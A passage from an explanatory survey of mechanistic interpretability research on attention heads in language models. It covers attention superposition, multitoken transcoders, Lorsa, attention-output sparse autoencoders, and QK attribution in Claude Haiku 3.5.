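Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Their main tool, the multitoken transcoder, reverses the last toy model: it builds features out of mixtures of heads. For one attention layer, it works in three steps:

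1. At each position $j$, an encoder reads the residual stream and computes how active every feature is, $e_f(x_j)$.
2. Each feature gets its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's real heads. The weights $\ell_{fh}$ can be negative, and together they form the feature's head loading vector.
3. The feature's activity moves along this pattern to position $i$, where a decoder writes it along a fixed direction $d_f$.

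The predicted output at position $i$ is then

$$\sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Bigl(\sum_h \ell_{fh} A^h_{ij}\Bigr)\, e_f(x_j)$$

A feature with loadings of +1 and −1 on the two heads in the earlier example would have the pattern (0.4, 0, −0.4). The transcoder can therefore represent jobs visible only in the sum. It takes the heads' patterns as given, so it can't explain how those patterns arise.

Many of the 100,000 features have clear attention patterns. One attends to whatever is surprising in the context, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features rely mostly on known induction heads. A common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which resembles the comparison in the example. But the transcoder has an extra pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so this type of feature doesn't necessarily combine two heads.

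Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features need several heads by training a second version that tied each feature to a single head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. The researchers called this "a moderate update" toward attention superposition.

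The better fit of the unrestricted version counts against a simple match between features and heads. Some improvement was expected, though, because a single-head transcoder is an unrestricted one with all but one loading per feature set to zero. The size of the gap is more informative, but a layer full of near-copies could produce a similar gap without containing any job that is visible only in the sum of its heads. For example, if three heads all do induction with slightly different attention patterns, one mixed feature can stand for all three, while the restricted version may need a separate feature for each.

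The unexplained attention in the single-head version is also ambiguous. Other heads may normally cancel it, as the second head canceled token 2 in the example, or the head may be polysemantic, since a feature tied to one head inherits all of that head's attention. Counts of units that span several heads have the same limitation. For units extracted by another method, He and colleagues give two estimates of the share that span several heads, about a quarter and about half. One of these units promotes "you" when it has occurred before and draws almost equally on two heads, but both are induction heads.

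Jermyn and colleagues also found evidence that representations span layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. We would expect this saving if almost every feature in one layer had a counterpart in the other, because the joint SAE could represent each matching pair with one feature.

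This is good evidence that the two layers carry much of the same information, but not that they compute one attentional feature together. Both layers take their values from the residual stream, which passes information forward, so a fact present at layer 4 may well still be there at layer 10. Overlap was also more likely because the researchers had picked the two layers with the clearest induction heads.

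In an attentional feature, where attention looks and what it moves seem to belong together. Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE, with no information about attention, and then moved its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a transcoder that learns both at once. They also fit the layer about as well or substantially worse, except when very few features were active and the error was high.

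Features also have no standard size. Since a transcoder feature writes along only one direction, a broad job such as copying shows up as a cluster of features with similar head loadings. The sizes of these clusters followed a smooth power law. If attention did two kinds of job, narrow skip-trigrams and broad copying, the clusters should have fallen into two groups, with many small ones and a few large ones. The smooth distribution makes the strict definition of superposition hard to apply to a real layer, because whether the layer has more jobs than heads depends on how finely we divide the clusters.

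### When the right computation is known

Researchers studying a language model have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. If a head looks uninterpretable, it may be polysemantic, it may do one part of a shared job, or the researchers may have divided up the computation in the wrong way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which theory specifies what the attention layers have to compute.

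The sequences come from several hidden factors that change independently. Imagine that each token reports the weather and the color of a traffic light. To predict the next token, a model must track both, but knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Theory predicts that transformers will store such factors in perpendicular subspaces of their activations, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how to find these subspaces and measure their overlap. One might expect each factor to have its own heads too.

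The study found that some heads specialize in one factor, some combine with others to update one factor, and some contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

Suppose the OV circuits of the two heads from the earlier example multiply the weather part of the residual stream by +1 in the first head and −1 in the second, and the traffic-light part by ½ in both. The weather update then uses the pattern (0.4, 0, −0.4), and the traffic-light update uses (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Neither head has either pattern, and both heads take part in both jobs. The jobs still don't interfere, because their outputs lie in perpendicular subspaces.

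The study introduces a measure, effective subspace attention, to recover the separate jobs. For each factor's subspace, it combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits do to that subspace. In the simplified example, this gives the weighted sums above. The measure shows the computation that theory predicts, even where the individual attention patterns are unreadable.

Training leaves the division among heads open because only the total matters for the predictions. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) shows this in a simplified model with three heads. If head $h$ multiplies feature $j$ by $c_{hj}$, the training objective fixes only the sum

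$$w_j = \sum_{h=1}^{3} c_{hj}$$

Models whose three heads have coefficients of (1, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (2, −1, 0) all produce a total of 1. Removing the second head would change nothing in the first model, reduce the total by a third in the second, and double it in the third. Researchers who ablated that head in different models would disagree about its role, even though the models make identical predictions.

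This is consistent with the theorem of Tran and colleagues that a layer's behavior determines its heads, because the theorem applies to softmax attention layers that agree on every possible input. In the three-head model, each head multiplies each feature by a fixed number, so different sets of heads can add up to the same result. The transformers trained on factored sequences only have to produce correct outputs for the inputs that those sequences produce, and many different sets of heads can do that.

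The factored-process study is good evidence that training can produce jobs visible only in the sum across heads. Its models learned their own attention patterns, unlike the model with five ready-made features. Its researchers also knew from theory what the computation should be, whereas the skip-trigram researchers had to work out afterward what their model was doing. The study doesn't show how often such jobs occur in language models. Sharing heads in this way doesn't require superposition, since there can be fewer factors than heads. Applying the measure requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

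### What would confirm it

Jermyn and colleagues ended their 2025 study more confident that attention superposition exists across both heads and layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still suspected that some attentional features span several heads but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

They would accept a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear in a few heads together, if those heads attend between the same tokens. The line-breaking heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 don't qualify, because each makes sense on its own. The same standard would exclude near-copies, such as the two induction heads that share the "you" unit.

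Luger and colleagues also hope to find a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do some other clear job when it is strongly active. Researchers already know of a similar feature for Hebrew text in MLP neurons. In attention, such a feature would be easy to miss because researchers usually label a head by looking at the examples where it is most active. Both HeadVis and the survey of GPT-2 small's 144 heads relied mainly on such examples.

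A single confirmed case in a real model would also give researchers something to reproduce in their next toy model. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that any existing toy model, including Anthropic's own, captures something that real heads do.

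## Can sparse dictionaries replace heads?

If a head can do several jobs and share a job with other heads, researchers may do better to learn units from data than to use heads. Sparse autoencoders already learn such units for MLP layers and the residual stream. To replace heads, a dictionary would have to separate the jobs inside each head and combine the parts of any job that several heads share.

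### Features of an attention layer's output

Kissane and colleagues, whose SAEs were the basis for the survey of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, trained one SAE per attention layer. It works in four steps:

1. Each head $h$ averages its value vectors using its attention pattern. This gives a vector $z^h$ of 64 numbers, which the output matrix has not yet touched.
2. Joining the 12 heads' vectors end to end gives 768 numbers.
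3. For each feature $f$, the SAE takes the dot product of this long vector with a learned encoder vector $w_f$, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The result is the feature's activation.
4. The SAE multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds them all up to approximate the original 768 numbers. A penalty during training keeps most activations at zero.

Kissane and colleagues joined the heads so that a feature could draw on several of them. They stopped before the output matrix because the heads' contributions are still separate there. Leaving out the constant, a feature's activation at position $i$ is

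$$a_f = \sum_h w_{f,h} \cdot z^h_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(w_{f,h} \cdot v^h_j\bigr)$$

where $w_{f,h}$ is the part of the encoder vector that reads head $h$ and $v^h_j$ is that head's value at position $j$. Each term belongs to one head and one source token. Kissane and colleagues call this division direct feature attribution.

In the "Ann hurt herself" example, the two heads' averages were 1.0 and 0.8. Suppose a feature reads the first at full strength and the second at half strength. Its activation at "herself" divides up like this:

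| | Ann | hurt | herself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

The total is the same 1.4 that appeared in the fourth slot of the residual stream, where we couldn't tell which head it came from. The method also works for the pair of heads that compared two tokens by canceling each other out. A feature that adds their outputs gets 2.8 from the first token, 0 from the second and −2.0 from the third, so we can see that the heads compare the first and third tokens.

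In GPT-2 small, the SAEs used between 3 and 21 features per token on average, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's approximation preserved 76–99% of the performance that the model would lose if that output were set to zero. An SAE for one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model, needed 90 features per token to recover 75%. Kissane and colleagues could interpret 66% of that SAE's features, compared with about 80% in GPT-2 small.

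Many features perform induction for a single token. Kissane and colleagues examined one, in a two-layer model, that predicts "board" when the current token came before "board" earlier in the text. They wrote a simple rule for when the feature should be active and compared it with the feature's actual activity on a million tokens. The feature was inactive in 68 cases where the rule applied, often because induction favored another token more strongly. When the feature was strongly active, the rule nearly always applied, but the feature was sometimes weakly active when the rule did not apply. Few descriptions of heads have passed such a direct test.

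### What the features added

The original study of the IOI circuit found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pick up the position of the first "John", but it did not establish how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues looked in layer 5, which contains induction heads. They replaced the layer's output with its SAE features plus whatever the SAE missed, then zeroed one feature at a time. Zeroing three of the features noticeably affected the model's preference for "Mary". These three respond to a repeated name whose first mention came before or after "and".

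This suggested that the model keeps track of which side of "and" the name was on. To test this without the SAE, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One set of sentences changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". With these outputs, the model retained 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

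The second result shows that the model doesn't only record whether a name came first or second in the sentence, since "alongside" doesn't change the order of the names. But 43% is a lot to keep if only "and" matters. Part of the signal may depend on order alone, or the model may treat "alongside" somewhat like "and".

The dictionary's features also showed that induction head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5 to attend strongly to the induction target, and a test on random tokens confirmed this. Head 5.1's attention to the target rose from under 0.3 with one matching token to over 0.7 with two or more, while 5.5's was already about 0.7 with one. In this case, the dictionary improved the description of the two heads but did not replace them.

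Jermyn and colleagues found attention-output features less useful when they added them to attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a given prompt. The added features showed in which layer and at which position information had moved, but they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from those.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to reproduce an attention layer's computation, as a transcoder does, and not just describe its output. It replaces a dozen or so heads with thousands of much simpler ones, called Lorsa units here to avoid confusion with the model's own heads. A Lorsa layer receives the same residual stream as the original layer and learns to predict the same output:

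1. The units form groups. Each group has one query matrix and one key matrix, as wide as an original head's, so all its units share an attention pattern.
2. Each unit $u$ reads a single number from every position, by taking the dot product of the residual vector with its own direction $r_u$. It averages these numbers using the group's pattern: $a_u = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(r_u \cdot x_j)$.
3. At each position, the layer keeps only the $K$ units with the largest activations.
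4. Each remaining unit writes its activation along a single fixed direction.

He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, using 800 million tokens for each:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
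| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Only about 1% of the units in Pythia are active at a time, but that is still 64 units, compared with 12 heads in the original layer. Explaining one token therefore involves more parts, and the explanation is simpler only if each part is much easier to understand than a head.

In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o described each sampled Lorsa unit from the text where it was most active, then used the description to predict the unit's activity on other text. It did the same for the unit's attention to earlier tokens, and repeated both tasks for features from attention-output SAEs that had as many features as Lorsa had units. Testing both kinds of prediction in each of Pythia's 12 layers gave 24 comparisons, each between about 100 Lorsa units and about 100 SAE features. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons and significantly lower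 in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

This is reasonable evidence that Lorsa units are about as interpretable as SAE features. It is only weak evidence that they are more interpretable, since about one of the 24 comparisons would come out significant by chance even if the two methods were equally good. The test also left out the original heads, so it doesn't show how much easier a Lorsa unit is to describe than a head.

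Many units are narrower versions of known heads. Some perform induction only for last names or only in Italian, while others continue number sequences or suppress copying. The 2026 version by He and colleagues adds "subtoken" induction heads, which match characters instead of whole tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues also found units for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about each number to the last position:

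| First number (36) | Second number (62) |
|---|---|
| Between 27 and 43 | Between 55 and 99 |
| Ends in 4, 5 or 6 | Between 38 and 63 |
| Ends in 6, 7 or 8 | Ends in 2 |

Only 36 meets all three conditions on the left, and only 62 meets all three on the right, though no single unit identifies either number. The conditions are simple, but some change with the operation. The unit for "ends in 2" responds in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2. A description of a learned unit based on one task can therefore be incomplete, just as it can for a head.

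### How many units span several heads?

Lorsa was meant to recover attentional features that several heads share, so He and colleagues checked how its units relate to the original heads of Pythia-160M. They expressed each unit's output as a weighted sum of the original heads' outputs. Because those outputs overlap, they used an oblique projection, which finds all the weights together instead of comparing the unit with one head at a time. They averaged the results over more than a million tokens and counted how many heads it took to account for over 90% of each unit:

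| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

By this count, about half the units span several heads, but the main text of the 2025 paper cites the same analysis for a figure of about 25%. That figure matches either the share of units that need exactly two heads or the share that need three or more, but not their sum. The count also depends on the 90% cutoff, since a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head counts as spanning two.

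Lorsa may also miss the computations that most undermine head-by-head analysis. Its attention weights come from a softmax, so they can't be negative, and no single unit can produce the attention pattern (0.4, 0, −0.4), which compares two tokens. Lorsa would need at least two units to do this, and they might just copy the two original heads. Multitoken transcoders don't have this limitation.

### Dead features

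Most Lorsa units in these experiments were never active, and neither were most features in the SAEs that He and colleagues trained on attention outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link these "dead" features to the shape of the data. They collected 10 million outputs from a layer and used singular values to measure how far the outputs spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the total, the effective rank is

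$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared across layers, datasets and model families. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the performance lost when the attention output is zeroed, while MLP outputs needed 95% of the dimensions.

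The 32 heads in that layer are each 128 wide, so together they could fill all 4,096 dimensions, but they don't, largely because the output matrix shrinks some directions and the heads write to overlapping directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest attention superposition as an intuitive explanation for the overlap, but duplicate heads would overlap too.

An SAE normally starts with random feature directions, many of which point mostly into dimensions where the outputs barely vary. Wang, Ge and colleagues instead started every feature inside the subspace where the outputs vary most. They also used an optimizer that updates a feature only when it is active. In an SAE with a million features, the two changes together reduced the share of dead features from 87% to under 1%. The new starting directions also reduced the number of dead units in Lorsa.

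Wang, Ge and colleagues consider the exact cause unresolved, but their result shows that much of the waste came from the training method. It also shows that keeping features alive is a poor goal in itself. At the largest sizes, an older remedy left fewer dead features than the new starting directions alone but reconstructed the outputs less accurately.

### How much do dictionaries leave out?

In one set of tests, Lorsa failed to account for about 11% of the variance in a layer's output. SAEs usually did better on the same layers, but their task is easier because their input is the vector they have to reproduce. The two methods tended to make large errors on the same tokens and in similar directions. He and colleagues take this as a sign that some part of attention's output doesn't fit the assumptions both methods share.

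A small error in a layer's output can matter a great deal if it affects the direction that decides between two answers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a substitute matches the layer's output, from replacement, which is how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's after the substitution. Transcoders did worse on replacement than their reconstruction scores would suggest.

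Researchers can keep a dictionary's reconstruction error as an extra term, as Kissane and colleagues did for IOI. This leaves the model's behavior unchanged and still lets them ablate individual features. But the error term, which nobody can interpret, may contain part of the computation for the task.

Researchers can also find out what a dictionary misses by comparing it with one built by hand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this for the IOI circuit in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their hand-built dictionary had directions for each possible indirect object, for each possible subject and for the order of the names. They then tried to change one of these properties by adding and removing as few features as possible. SAEs trained on IOI sentences needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on ordinary text, but neither kind controlled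 the model as well as the hand-built dictionary.

The comparison favors the hand-built dictionary, because its makers already knew what mattered for the task. But it does show that the SAEs missed better directions. One reason was that when an activation contained two relevant properties, the SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even when the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

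### One behavior, many features

Makelov and colleagues also found the opposite problem. SAEs trained on the task often learned many more than two features for a property with only two values, such as the order of the names, and most of these features had no clear interpretation. The three features that Kissane and colleagues found for the two sides of "and" may be a mild case of this.

Splitting is especially likely in attention because SAE features, Lorsa units and multitoken transcoder features each write along a single direction, so a broad task such as copying requires many of them. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features of the form "this token is next by induction". A list of these features is a much longer explanation than "copy whatever followed this token last time", and it doesn't show that one rule covers them all.

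Researchers can regroup the pieces afterward. Lorsa's units already come in groups, with 64 units sharing each attention pattern in Pythia. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. They still treat the units as separate because units in a group often do related but distinct things, and sometimes have no apparent connection.

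Jermyn and colleagues tried to let training decide how wide each unit should be. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate an original layer, with a complexity penalty based on the product of a QK-circuit term and an OV-circuit term. In theory, this penalty would split unrelated skip-trigrams into separate narrow heads but keep induction as one wide head. The trained layer contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. The researchers think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

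Splitting is sometimes useful, since the finer features revealed the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5. But how finely the features are split depends partly on settings that researchers choose, such as the number of features and the width of each output.

### Does a unit belong to the model or to the dictionary?

If a dictionary's features are real units of the model, a second dictionary trained on the same data should contain them too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random starting points have shared as little as 30% of their features. Some researchers have concluded that SAE features are useful descriptions but not the only way to divide a model into parts.

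Song and colleagues reply that better methods give more consistent results. To compare two dictionaries with $n$ features each, they pair up the features so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(f,g)} \bigl|\cos(d_f, d'_g)\bigr|$$

SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, as Lorsa does with its units, scored about 0.80 on activations from a language model. This score is an average that could combine many near-perfect matches with many poor ones, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features were the same, and it isn't directly comparable with the 30%.

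They also argue mathematically that if every activation is a sum of at most $k$ features, and no two such sums give the same vector, then given enough varied examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must contain the same features, up to order and scale. On artificial data with 16 known features, SAEs with a fixed number of active features scored 0.97 at recovering the true directions, against 0.63 for standard SAEs.

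The argument is weaker for real models, because their dictionaries don't reconstruct the data perfectly and nobody knows the true number of features. The theorem also relies on a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 for $n=16$ features with $k=3$ active at a time and would exceed any possible dataset for a dictionary the size of Lorsa's.

Even dictionaries that agree perfectly could be wrong, since they could be built on the same wrong assumption. Kissane and colleagues trained one encoder on all the heads together so that features could span several of them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies a model that matches images with text, trains a separate encoder for each head to prevent features from spanning heads. With separate encoders, no feature's activation can depend on more than one head, however the model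 works. One dictionary alone therefore can't show how many units span several heads.

Some learned units are close to parts the model already has. About half of Lorsa's units come mostly from one head, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". For the others, the best evidence comes from experiments on the original model. The "and" signal and the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5 both passed such tests, so those findings would stand even if another SAE divided up the layer differently. Few of the thousands of other features have been tested this way, and until they are, it is safer to treat them as hypotheses about the model than as parts of it.

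### Attention patterns

Attention-output SAEs take the attention patterns as given. They can show that a feature drew on "Mary" through a certain head, but not why the head attended to "Mary". Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, but they are no simpler than those of the original heads. The error rose sharply when He and colleagues made the queries and keys narrower than those of the original heads, or allowed fewer separate patterns than the layer had heads. A Lorsa unit writes along one direction but uses 64 dimensions in Pythia and 128 in Llama to compute where to attend. Some units may need this many dimensions, since an induction unit has to match many different tokens with their earlier occurrences. Jermyn and colleagues also struggled to reproduce attention patterns with a modest number of one-dimensional matching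 rules.

He and colleagues also tested Lorsa with the original heads' query and key matrices held fixed. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned its own matrices. The improvement suggests that the learned patterns aren't just copies of the originals, but it is small given how much more freedom Lorsa had. This is some evidence for using heads to describe where a layer attends, even if they are too coarse to describe what information it moves.

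More recent tools also try to explain the attention patterns. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys, and judges them by how well they jointly reproduce the attention pattern. OpenMOSS, the research group that developed Lorsa, has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, these models are available for Qwen3-1.7B and show which pairs of query and key features contribute most to a Lorsa unit's attention.

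Such a model covers both attention and MLP layers, but it needs a different kind of dictionary for each. Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats this as a general weakness of methods that decompose activations, and argues for decomposing the weights instead.

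## Why does a head attend where it does?

Features can help explain why a head attends to one token position over another, as well as what information it moves, because the head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, where SAEs already find features. Researchers who take this approach still treat heads as routes between positions.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active at each position of one prompt, and its edges measure how much one feature contributed to another. Anthropic's original version held every attention pattern fixed at the values it had on that prompt. Fixing the patterns makes each head a linear operation, so contributions add up, but the graph does not explain why a head attends to one position rather than another.

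*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Claude Haiku 3.5. In one, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

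The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list. But it leaves out the interesting step, how the model chose B over A and C, because the attention patterns are frozen.

### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by rewriting the attention score in terms of features. An SAE expresses the residual vector at the query position $i$ as a sum of feature directions $v_f$, each multiplied by its activation $a_f(i)$, plus a constant bias and an error. It does the same at the key position $j$. Since the score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ before scaling, they can substitute both sums and multiply out:

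$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;=\; \sum_f \sum_g a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\, \bigl(v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g\bigr) \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

They call this QK attribution. The weight in parentheses is fixed for each head and measures how strongly feature $f$ in the query draws the head's attention to feature $g$ in the key. A negative weight reduces that attention.

A longer version of the first prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue". With invented numbers, they might look like this:

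| | Key: "token after 'Mary'", active at 1 | Key: "name of aunt or uncle", active at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary", active at 2 | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 0 |
| Query: "name of aunt or uncle", active at 1 | 0 | 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

The score is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The first match is ordinary induction, and the second is for a relative's name, whatever that name is. No single pair of directions could reproduce this table, so even one head can prefer one token for several independent reasons. The real heads also had weak cross terms, and they had more than two such reasons, including a general bias toward names.

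### Head loadings

QK attribution explains a score once researchers know which head to examine. To find the right heads, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the head loading is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \bigl(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s\bigr)\, A^h_{ij}$$

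Suppose the source feature has an activation of 2 and the target feature has an activation of 1. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the source position and its OV weight between the two features is 0.5, its loading is 0.8. A second head that puts 0.9 of its attention there but has an OV weight of zero contributes nothing to this edge.

The formula works only if each edge crosses a single layer. Between features several layers apart, information can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each layer offers 13 options (one of the heads, or none), so three layers allow 2,197 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. However, some edges then pass through an MLP layer, which isn't linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. They had also tried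 multitoken transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, but those built up larger errors from layer to layer.

### Induction and multiple choice

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the end of the text. Their attention scores are higher for names in general, and higher still for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. Because the features remained available to the rest of the model, this is good evidence that they affect the prediction through these heads' attention.

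The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect the number is this high because of self-repair, in which later heads begin attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. If they are right, the 3–10% figure includes heads that contribute little unless others fail, so it overstates how many are normally important.

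Induction also needs earlier heads to copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". In the standard account, these heads attend to the previous token, whatever it is. In this prompt, their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Matching first names to titles isn't enough to pick out the right title when the text contains two. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, but they expect it to matter.

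For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend more to keys containing "correct answer" features. Part of this effect comes from the constant bias in the query, so it is always present. It is stronger when the query also contains features for being about to answer such a question. When they subtracted the "correct answer" feature from option B's key and added it to the key for A or C, the model's answer changed as expected from this mechanism. On ordinary text, the answer-selection head followed a broader rule.

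A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, challenges this kind of account with prompts that list the options before the question. A language model can't use later tokens while processing "1945", so it can't mark that option as correct before the question appears. Any model that answers such prompts well must use some other mechanism. The post tests only Llama 3 models, and it identifies mechanisms by the heads with the largest direct effects. Its author concedes that a correct-answer mechanism could go undetected if it works indirectly or uses the same heads. So the objection limits how far the explanation generalizes, but it doesn't undermine the interventions on the original prompt.

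### Concordance and discordance heads

Features explained what heads do in the examples so far, but Kamath and colleagues also found a case where features alone were not enough. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

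A feature for plausible properties of things led to "Yes" in the prompt with "yellow", and a feature for discordant statements led to "No" in the prompt with "red". Both features received strong input from "banana", mostly from generic features for nouns. The inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but the differences didn't explain the opposite results.

Concordance heads attend from a color to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. QK attribution shows that pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" does the reverse. The two groups' OV circuits then turn similar information about "banana" into different verdicts. A graph that listed only features and added up the contributions of all heads would hide which group attended to "banana",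 and that determines the answer.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, without changing the prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up a single head's output also flipped the answer, though scaling up several heads together had a stronger effect. The first experiment is better evidence of what normally happens, because amplifying a head shows only what it can do.

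Changing "No" to "Yes" took more steering than the reverse. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one clear mismatch is enough for the model to reject it.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers five apart match the "5", which attracts the concordance heads. If a 6 replaces the 5, the discordance heads attend more. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. They call their conclusions preliminary and don't yet know which other properties these heads can check. But the two tasks share little vocabulary, which makes it more likely that the heads do a general job rather than one specific to fruit.

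### How many heads carry one edge?

If heads are routes, an explanation is short only when few heads carry each edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". They needed more than 40 of the model's 144 heads to account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small".

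They then trained the model further, with a gate on each pair of tokens in each head and a penalty for leaving gates open. The penalty grew until the model's prediction error reached a limit of 3.50, just above its original 3.48. Only 0.22% of the possible connections remained, and five heads now carried the same 80%. Over ten attribution graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90% of an edge.

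The model can therefore do nearly as well with much simpler attention. But the further training changed the model, so the five heads explain the retrained model, not the original. Draye and colleagues report that the mechanism agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in French, but the agreement is loose. In Claude Haiku 3.5, suppressing "opposite" features in the query made the model offer synonyms of "small", while in the retrained GPT-2 the "opposite" features acted through the keys.

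### Tracing signals without an SAE

QK attribution requires a trained SAE at every layer. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella instead look for the relevant directions in the head's own weights. They start from the problem that almost every earlier head writes something that a later head's queries or keys can read, but most of it has little effect on where the later head attends.

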